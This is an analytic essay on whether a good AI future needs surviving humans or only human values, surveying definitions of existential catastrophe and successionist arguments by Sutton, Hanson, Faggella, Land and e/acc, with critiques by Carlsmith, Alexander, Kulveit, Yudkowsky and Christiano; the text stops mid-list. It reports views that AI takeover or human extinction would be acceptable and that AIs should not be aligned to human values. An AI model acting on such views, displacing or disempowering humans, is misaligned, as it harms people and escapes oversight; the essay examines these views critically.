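# Does a Good AI Future Need Surviving Humans, or Only the Survival of Human Values?

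## Which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the closely related idea of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), with examples including nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence. People who worry about advanced AI have used both terms since. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. But writers define the terms differently, and their definitions determine whether human extinction is always an existential catastrophe and whether one could happen with every human still alive.

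AI makes these differences matter in practice. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody in charge of the planet, whereas an AI that displaced humanity would still be there afterwards. An AI successor is an AI or AI civilisation that replaces humans as the main force shaping the future. It might pursue goals that every human would find pointless, or care about much of what people care about. Some technologists and philosophers think replacement by AI would be acceptable or even good, a view called successionism. Others think it would be a disaster whatever the successor is like.

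In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) argues that two people may both oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would be content, or pleased, to see a successor species take its place. Torres had earlier made a similar objection to a one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) objected that some signatories do not mean by "extinction" what most readers do.

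### Four outcomes and three meanings of "human values"

Humans can survive or die out, and so can human values. That leaves four outcomes to judge:

- Humans and their values both survive. People live on alongside powerful AI, and the future goes broadly as they would want.
- AI successors carry human values forward, but no humans remain.
- Humans survive without their values, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove.
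- Neither survives. In the stock example, an AI built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the planet into paperclips.

Hardly anyone defends a future in which AI turns everything into paperclips. The argument is mostly about the two mixed cases, in which either humans or human values survive but not both. How to judge them depends heavily on what "human values" means. The term can mean people's present preferences, what they would endorse after careful reflection with better information, or whatever is objectively good, assuming that humans are at least trying to discover it.

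*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes a case that shows how these meanings differ. A fully reliable genie will grant humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the wish. Bostrom points out that humanity would still face a serious existential risk, because the future that looks best when humanity chooses might be dismally flawed. Judged by present preferences, nothing has gone wrong, because humans are alive and have what they wanted. But if wiser people would have rejected the wish, humans have survived but their reflective values have not. And if there are objective facts about value, even a wish that passed every test of reflection could be a mistake.

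In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that the last two meanings are often interchangeable. A moral realist can speak of the correct moral view, and someone who doubts that there is one can speak instead of the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. This works well enough when humans do the reflecting, but less well for AI successors, whose reflection might lead them to conclusions that humans would never accept. A realist could still say that such an AI had found the moral truth, even though someone who cares about human reflective values would say that it had lost those values.

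### The main definitions

The simplest test is whether the human species survives. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, adopted it for a research agenda aimed at computer scientists. They consider AI powerful enough to transform the Earth in ways humans cannot stop, and they call such a system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They chose survival because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. A benevolent successor that made human life impossible would fail this test, as would the paperclip maker. The test does not cover humans who survive in misery, and Critch and Krueger deliberately leave wider catastrophes aside.

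Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, which is broader than the human species. In 2002 an existential risk was one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". The 2013 definition covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom uses "humanity" in 2013 as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent life, arguing that the boundary of a biological species need not coincide with anything people have reason to value. It need not be a catastrophe if humans evolved or re-engineered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people of today, and permanently ruling out such a change might itself be one.

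The extinction half of this definition is hard to apply to AI. If a paperclip-making superintelligence killed everyone, Earth-originating intelligent life would not, strictly speaking, have died out, because the superintelligence is intelligent and comes from Earth. The outcome would still be a catastrophe, because the potential for desirable development would be gone. Bostrom's 2002 paper reflects this ambiguity. It lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the sudden extinctions, but puts one that takes over and carries out faulty goals under a different heading.

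In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents they give rise to.

Hilary Greaves gives the fullest treatment in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), which offers two reasons not to equate existential catastrophe with human extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction can be the problem. Second, replacement by AI or some other kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the properties that made humans special, which for Greaves are intelligence and sentience. She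 adds in a footnote that even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Greaves's preferred definition is an event that "brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction" of humanity's expected value, where expected value is the average over possible futures, weighted by how probable each is on the evidence. Leaving the permanence condition aside, the core of it is an inequality:

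V₀ − V_C > α (V₀ − V_X)

Here V₀ is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C is what it would be if event C happened, V_X is what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is some large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable choices. Suppose V₀ is 100, V_X is 0, and AI systems replace humanity. If their future is worth 70, the loss is 30, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe at either value of α. If their future is worth 30, the loss is 70, which counts if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The number of surviving humans affects the result only through its effect on value.

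With "values" taken in the reflective sense, the verdicts come out like this:

| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Humans and values survive | Successors carry the values, no humans | Humans survive without the values | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species survival (Critch and Krueger) | No | Yes, if humans could not have survived | Not covered | Yes |
| Bostrom | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if beyond repair | Yes |
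| Ord | No, if potential stays intact | No, if they are moral agents | Yes, if it lasts | Yes |
| Greaves | No, if expected value holds up | No, if enough value remains | Yes, if the loss is large and permanent | Yes |

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all count successors to humanity as well as humans, but they set different conditions. Bostrom's phrase requires intelligence, Ord's note requires moral agency, and Greaves's discussion requires both sentience and intelligence. An unconscious AI that reasoned carefully about right and wrong might meet Ord's condition and still, on Greaves's account, leave a world of no value unless it made other beings who could enjoy it. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion because of the potential that would be lost, and one of his 2013 examples of a ruined future is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness.

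### Extinct in which sense

Torres has terms for what these definitions leave out. In a 2023 article, Torres defines terminal extinction as *Homo sapiens* dying out for good, whether or not anything follows. Final extinction also requires that the species leave no successors. In normative extinction, successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that kills everyone and makes paperclips causes both terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI is itself a successor.

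Torres uses the distinction to accuse the futurists who did most to popularise AI risk of wanting to prevent final and normative extinction without ultimately caring about terminal extinction. This is a largely fair reading of the definitions, since none of Bostrom, Ord or Greaves treats the permanent loss of *Homo sapiens* as enough by itself for an existential catastrophe. But it goes too far as a claim about what these people care about. Someone can exclude an event from a technical category and still think it would be terrible, and a takeover that killed eight billion people would be an atrocity on almost any moral view, however splendid the civilisation that followed.

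In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct, the process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Torres holds an equivalence view, on which all the badness of extinction lies in the suffering and the lives cut short during the process. On this view, the loss of the species is not bad in itself, so extinction would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose to have no children. Further-loss views add the badness of whatever never gets to exist afterwards. Successors can make up for at least part of that further loss, but not for the badness of the dying. Greaves, who measures how bad outcomes are against premature extinction, concedes that her approach needs a different benchmark for anyone who denies that such extinction is enormously bad.

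In October 2026 Torres complained, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, that journalists who use the word "successionism" give the impression that AI replacement is the only way influential people in Silicon Valley want to see humanity superseded. Many who reject replacement by AI hope instead that humans will merge with machines or upload their minds, so that transformed humans inherit the world. Torres counts this as favouring extinction too, because ordinary humans would be useless to such posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

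The complaint about vocabulary is right, because a future of uploaded or re-engineered people could bring terminal extinction just as surely as a future of AI successors, and a debate limited to AI replacement would leave that out. The charge of favouring extinction is weaker. Torres admits that one can want posthumans without wanting them to replace anybody, and calls this the coexistence view. The case against this view is a prediction that posthumans would not keep humans around. Someone who holds the view but doubts the prediction does not favour human extinction, though they may be wrong about the risk.

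Brain emulations, minds copied from human brains and run on computers, are the hardest case to classify. Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them carried on. They cite Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described people replacing themselves with digital copies of their own minds, and Robin Hanson, who in 2016 described an economy where most of the work is done by emulations modified and selected for their ability to do it. Critch and Krueger decline to answer because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most present-day safety research. That is reasonable for a technical agenda, but it means their test, which they chose for being easy to agree on, doesn't settle this case.

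Both versions are terminal extinction in Torres's terms, but neither is final extinction. Bostrom says that a successful upload would keep the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If so, Moravec's future loses nothing that the broader definitions protect. Hanson's future is less safe, because minds that someone has edited and selected for productivity may drift far from the people they came from. In that respect they resemble AI successors more than they resemble Moravec's copies, since a human origin does not guarantee human values in either the present or the reflective sense.

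### When humans survive and their values do not

Only one of the four classes of existential disaster in Bostrom's 2002 paper requires extinction. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arrives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the things people value slowly and irreversibly disappear, or nearly disappear. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could produce a shriek by giving it their own idiosyncratic values. Competition between replicators could produce a whimper by eroding what people value, without anyone intending it.

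The 2013 paper renames the classes, and the most relevant here is "flawed realization". Humanity reaches something close to the highest technology possible, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it contains only a small part of the achievable value and nobody can fix it later. Bostrom acknowledges that this requires a value judgement. In 2002 he had shown how much the classification can depend on that judgement, though he left the problem unresolved. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a wonderful posthuman world eighty years from now would be a catastrophe, unless medicine or cryonics had kept those people from dying.

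Permanent stagnation, another of the 2013 classes, covers any future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. This would include a population that lived contentedly at about today's level of technology until the Earth became uninhabitable. Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe even though humans and their present preferences would survive. The founding definitions therefore do not commit AI risk work to protecting humanity roughly as it is.

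Lasting dictatorship is the standard case of survival under bad values. Greaves uses it to test what Ord's word "potential" could mean. In her example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover does not reduce it, because the regime could still be overthrown. If potential means what humanity could expect to achieve by acting as well as it can, the takeover again does not count as a catastrophe, because the worry is that humanity will not act that way. Greaves concludes that potential has to mean expected value, which makes the takeover a catastrophe from the day it happens, even though escape remains possible.

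A regime whose subjects are happy is harder to classify. Bostrom cites *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a placid, drugged and engineered society, as a well-known picture of a crunch. Greaves generally describes disasters short of extinction as massive losses of total welfare, and a large, contented population might not involve one. But she allows that a big enough loss of some other kind of value could count. If people are happy but have lost their freedom and any wish for it, whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe depends on whether freedom matters apart from how life feels. How much human control over events is worth in itself is also disputed.

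### A sum about survival

MacAskill compares the value of ensuring survival with the value of improving the future, using numbers close to his own views. He assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. If that best future scores 100, the expected value is 8 points. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives, while leaving the risk to survival unchanged, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

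The sum depends on the assumptions that not surviving is worth about zero and that the extra futures gained by preventing disaster are as good as the rest. MacAskill himself doubts the second assumption because a world that needed saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, so 2 points may be an overestimate. He also leaves out how hard each task is. Improving the future is probably harder to make progress on, so he claims only that the two goals are roughly similar in priority.

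MacAskill explains survival in two ways, which seem to differ on whether replacement by valuable successors counts as "not surviving". His main text describes survival as avoiding catastrophes like extinction or permanent disempowerment, which suggests that any AI takeover would count as failure. A footnote defines it as avoiding a near-total loss of value. Only the footnote's definition fits the arithmetic, which treats not surviving as worth zero, because a civilisation of successors with good values is not worth zero. Elsewhere in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a near-best future could come from a society run by AI systems, if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it.

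The value of guaranteeing human survival depends on which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that in half of the 20% of cases where humans do not survive, successors build a future as good as the one humans would have built, at 10% of the best. Those cases already contribute 1 point of expected value, so guaranteeing human survival adds only 1 point, instead of the 2 it would add if every future without humans were worth nothing. If successors did as well as humans in all of the 20%, guaranteeing human survival would add nothing. Someone who thinks human survival matters in itself will see this as a fault in the scale, which doesn't count it.

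## Arguments for welcoming AI successors

The idea that people should welcome AI successors is older than today's AI companies. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1987 looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" when they called themselves our descendants. Moravec's book *Mind Children* followed in 1988. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. The successors Moravec imagined included digital copies of people, whereas more recent arguments are mostly for welcoming minds that were never human.

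### Inevitability and cosmic history

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks succession is coming whether people like it or not, and gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
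2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it, and he regards all four steps of his argument as certain.

The first step is weaker than that. People can disagree about how to run the world and still agree not to build a particular machine. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the leading AI companies to slow down. According to Wright, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon backed him, while President Trump called the idea a "SICK conspiracy" that helped China. Sutton's argument depends on a slowdown being impossible to coordinate, which is still an open question.

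The augmented humans in his conclusion may not last long either. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but that the human now adds nothing. He expects any period in which human-machine hybrids outperform pure AI to be similarly short, which would leave AI as the only successor.

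Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that succession is good, and Sutton says it could turn out well or badly. He has two separate reasons for being glad about it. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a triumph of that effort. The second is that, from the point of view of the universe, succession begins a new stage. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Until now, minds have come from replication, and people can have children without understanding how a child's intelligence works. Designed minds could be understood and deliberately changed, and could go on to design others. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting this stage.

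But a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. The universe will eventually run down, and nobody takes pride in that. An AI that turned the planet into paperclips would also be a designed being that designs others, so it would belong to the new stage just as much as a wise and kind AI would. Patel made a related point about kinship. Although Nazis were human, anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over world affairs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of things is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian under the tsar could have said the same and would still have been wise to ask what kind of revolution was being offered.

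Patel then suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He accepted that teaching general principles might be reasonable, but thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes Sutton in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as saying that people guide and teach their children, who then grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different.

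Sutton also said it is very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his first step. If succession happens because nobody can stop it, it isn't voluntary for the people who would have stopped it if they could.

Sutton's public talks give no sign that he has changed his mind. An undated abstract for his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, to be met with courage and pride. In May 2026 he lectured at MIT on how to build such an AI, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He wants a system that has nothing specific to the world in its design, sets its own problems, and learns from experience instead of from human knowledge that engineers put in. That goal poses a problem for another argument in favor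 of AI successors.

### Descent

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes have been in culture, not DNA. People are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, because they want AIs that can share their world, and those AIs will pass the tendencies on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that AIs carry our genes, and that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours an instinct to support our descendants, even very strange ones.

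Hanson compares AI with settling space. Someone might want to keep everybody on Earth because space is so much bigger that the people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone at home. Hanson thinks this person is confused. People in space don't exist yet, so they are one kind of descendant that people on Earth might have, rather than a rival group to be hostile to. He sees AIs as descendants who spread out through the space of possible minds.

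Comparing AI successors to human settlers on Mars assumes what is in dispute. The settlers would have human minds, so nobody doubts that they could be happy or that they would know murder was wrong, but both are in question for AIs. And anyone, on Earth or Mars, who expected the settlers to come back and kill everyone would have a good reason to object. The appeal to natural selection is no stronger, because selection does not favour contraception either, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to give it up.

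It is also unclear how much AIs will inherit from humans. A language model trained on human writing absorbs a lot of culture, but it may write well about friendship without caring about it. Sutton's ideal AI would start with much less human culture. If he is right that systems that learn from their own experience will outperform those built on human knowledge, AIs will inherit less of what Hanson expects them to get from us just as they become most powerful.

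Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of partiality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* In his reconstruction, the worriers fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations. He argues that AIs will fit into roles that humans have shaped, and that laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. He also expects human values to drift far from ours even without AI. They have changed enormously since ancient Greece, mostly through competition, accident and economic change rather than careful reflection, and he thinks the drift will continue and speed up. On this view, if our human and AI descendants will both be alien to us, preferring the humans is mere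 group loyalty.

Carlsmith finds the first half of Hanson's argument under-argued. Training an AI to fit into the economy doesn't guarantee that it will have values like ours, and laws that protect humans may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power. A reader commenting on the essay defends Hanson, saying that AIs need not form a united front. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have no common cause. That makes a coordinated uprising less likely, but it is less reassuring if the AIs compete peacefully for a world in which people no longer matter to any of them.

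Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about value drift, and that future humans would build a world we'd find worthless even after full reflection. Anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to steer it more, and to steer the humans as well as the AIs. This need not mean freezing today's opinions, since people can leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection.

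Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a bad test, because almost any being is glad to have the values it has. Even a civilisation devoted to causing suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented it. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad about how our values turned out. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, then its abolition was progress by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason drove most of the change, and if he is right, it's hard to see why the Greeks' failure to control us should be a model for us.

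Carlsmith still feels uneasy about shaping the values of those who come later, and thinks people working on AI should too. He notes that present-day AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing than choosing which of two possible people to create does. Hanson is at least right that the realistic alternative to an AI future is a human future whose values also change, so a defender of human survival cannot assume that our descendants will keep what we care about.

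### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. People who accuse defenders of humanity of speciesism argue that it is a prejudice like racism and that digital minds could have interests as real as ours. They conclude that wanting humans rather than machines to inherit the future is also a prejudice.

The best-known charge of speciesism in this debate comes from a 2015 quarrel between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk testified about it in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. He said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans, as Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports. Musk also described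 the quarrel in an interview with Tablet magazine, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) published in Chinese translation that December. There he said that it happened at his birthday party in Napa, and that he told Page humans must still exist in the future, not only machine consciousness. He said Page called him a speciesist for taking humanity's side, and he asked Page which side he was on.

Both accounts come from Musk, and the story that he founded OpenAI because of Page's indifference helped his case in court. Page accepts human extinction outright only in the testimony. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) attributes to Page the belief that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This belief is close to Sutton's view and doesn't by itself require anyone to die.

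Whatever Page said, the accusation proves less than it seems to. If equal interests deserve equal weight, an AI may not kill humans for its own convenience, just as humans may not torment a conscious machine. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, conscious and more advanced than us, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He thinks resisting the aliens would not be bigoted, just as a Native American was not racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

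Many of the people who worry most about AI don't fit the description. Carlsmith points out that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a worldwide shutdown of AI research, are willing to care about AI welfare and do not mind that machines are made of silicon. They fear successors with worthless goals. Some partiality toward one's own kind may also be a legitimate reason to want humans to survive.

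Eleven years after the quarrel, Musk's critics accused him of having changed sides. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something greater. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the alarmed responses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that humanity is building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading,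 that Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety.

The post does not address what should happen to humans once the superintelligence is on its way. The December interview supports the milder reading. Musk told Tablet that machine intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should remain as a backstop because nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is. His favourite future is the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. Humans survive in that future mostly as beneficiaries of decisions made by machines, so even the milder reading leaves them little control.

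### Worthy successors and intelligence for its own sake

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, supports succession only by a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He emphasises two traits, consciousness and the capacity to keep developing new powers and forms of value. In June 2025 he brought AI researchers and philosophers together in San Francisco for a symposium on the idea. In his tweets, some of which Kulveit quotes, he says more bluntly that he wants a being that stands above humans as humans stand above rodents.

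The worthy successor position is more careful than Sutton's or Hanson's because a paperclip maker would fail its conditions. But some people who use the phrase drop the conditions. Torres describes how Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, argued for building a worthy successor and added that if it broke down human bodies to build data centres, people should "accept that fate". Musk fired him. The comparison with rodents suggests this conclusion, since humans do not treat rodents well. But we might expect a being that was morally better than us, and not just cleverer, to treat us better than we treat rodents.

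Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act on the bolder claim that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Faggella's criteria support only the modest claim, and someone would still have to check that the successor meets them. Alexander thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. On that view, even a convinced successionist has reason to want AI safety solved first. But some successionists reject this. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in a definition that Torres quotes, says successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors.

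The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and drops the conditions. He argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal, so intelligence will become its own purpose. The competitive claim is doubtful, because an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would also have good reason to become more intelligent so that it could make more of them. Even if an AI reliably outcompeted the others, it might not be worth having. As Alexander points out, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but few give it a reason to make music, and nobody knows whether the most effective minds would be conscious.

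Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, draws a similar conclusion from thermodynamics. In its founding notes, a writer using the name Beff Jezos states that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. E/acc aims to speed this up. An early e/acc website said, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure," which expresses indifference to terminal extinction rather than a wish for it.

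This argument from physics has the same flaw as Sutton's, since a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. If the universe really tends toward such futures, our help is hardly needed. Energy use is also a poor measure of value, because a civilisation that burned whole stars to run paperclip factories would score very highly on it.

Not every accelerationist wants AI to replace humans. The investor Marc Andreessen insists in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that humans will always be the masters of technology, though Kulveit lists the manifesto among the sources successionism draws on. Andreessen's view is overconfident about human control, but it is nearly the opposite of wanting to hand the world over to AI.

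### Why such views spread

Kulveit asks why people would find successionism attractive, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it experiences, including conflicts among its own beliefs. People who build AI face several such conflicts. They think of themselves as good, yet most of them know the basic arguments that their work could end in disaster. They see that AI may make human achievement obsolete, which is sad. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technological progress usually makes life better. A story in which AI's triumph is the next step of evolution removes all this discomfort at once, because it presents the builders as heroes on the right side of history and the future as good.

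Ideas that relieve discomfort can spread whether or not they are true. Kulveit thinks people assemble them from existing attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and the picture of AIs as children. He adds that chatbots may now help, since some AI personas win protection and attention by claiming to be conscious. Wright thinks the influence runs the other way, and that the old dream of escaping biology gives Silicon Valley a motive to build such machines whatever the risk. Both could be true. But Moravec was writing in 1987, long before anyone building AI had much reason to feel guilty about a disaster, so relief from guilt cannot explain where the idea came from. It might explain why the idea has spread lately, but Kulveit offers no measurements to show that it has, and he says other excuses, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI",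 are more popular.

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his account of why it spreads would apply equally well if it were true, since people can believe true things because they find them comforting. One commenter observed that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety, and Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the ideas that spread among people who expect AI to cause disaster. But if people who build AI would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was right, as his account suggests, then the belief of some brilliant ones gives an outsider very little evidence for it.

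## What would make a future without humans valuable

If no humans remain, the value of the future depends on what their successors are like and what they do with the universe. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morality and from the ways humans revise it. He calls value fragile because a future shaped by values missing even one important part of ours could be nearly worthless.

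### A mind that lacks only boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It would look for the best experience it could create, then replay that experience until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach, because nothing in its values counts against repetition. Each replay might be delightful, but most of what people hope for from the future would be missing.

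In a second example, a mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last kind of mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily share human boredom, even though boredom is useful. A mind with a fixed goal needs to explore only while exploring is likely to turn up something better, and after that it does best by repeating the best option it has found. One critic objects that fruit flies and coastguards search in similar patterns because those patterns are efficient, so the urge to explore is not unique to humans. This is a good reason to expect AIs to be curious when exploring helps them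 reach their goals, but not to expect them to want novelty for its own sake, as humans do.

Yudkowsky claims that value has many parts, but not that it can exist only in humans. He would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things we couldn't begin to understand. "That's what the Future looks like if things go right," he writes. In *In Praise of Boredom* he calls sympathy, boredom and consciousness the most important human qualities, and says that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends. This is hard to reconcile with his insistence that a good future must inherit human morality in detail, unless he means that such minds are possible but an AI project is very unlikely to produce them by accident.

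Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, takes the same position in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He would count a future full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun as a win. But he expects AIs to make the future bleak, because the wish for alien minds to flourish is itself a human value, which he doesn't expect them to share by default. An ant queen wouldn't wish people well just because they wished her well. When Soares says AIs must share our values, he means broad ones like this, not a preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate.

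The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares wasn't engaging with people like Hanson and Sutton, who think sterile AI futures are unrealistic. Christiano also argued that AIs might care slightly about weaker creatures, as humans do, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. That bears more on whether humans survive than on whether the AI's own projects have value, since an AI could set aside a trillionth of its resources for humans and turn the rest into paperclips.

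### Christiano's good successor

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, and an unaligned AI has aims of its own. In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see flourish. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He asks how the AI would use the other stars and galaxies, and mostly leaves aside what would happen to people on Earth.

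Christiano distinguishes an AI that is a moral patient, whose welfare matters for its own sake, from an AI whose preferences are good. It could be wrong to mistreat a conscious AI and also disastrous to give it what it wants. He worries that compassionate people will argue that an AI is a moral patient and think they have shown that its preferences are good, especially once companies can build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. He accepts that people might be cruel to AIs that deserve better. But for the long-term future, he thinks an AI's experiences matter far less than its preferences, which determine what it does with everything else.

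People who expect to be happy with whatever AIs want often think of AIs as children. Christiano thinks corporations are an equally good comparison. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" pursuing its own strange version of profit, rather than automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange art. He says neither comparison is remotely accurate, so nobody should rely on the comparison to children.

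Christiano nevertheless thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. One reason is the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want to be treated in their place. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, even if they had nothing to offer in return. Humans have a similar power over an unaligned AI, because we got here first and can refuse to build it. If refusing meant a serious risk of extinction, a good cosmic citizen might hand over control instead. The argument would be strongest if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, but a trained neural network does not.

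His second argument, which he calls "completely insane", tries to supply such an AI:

1. Simulate an Earth-like planet, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours.
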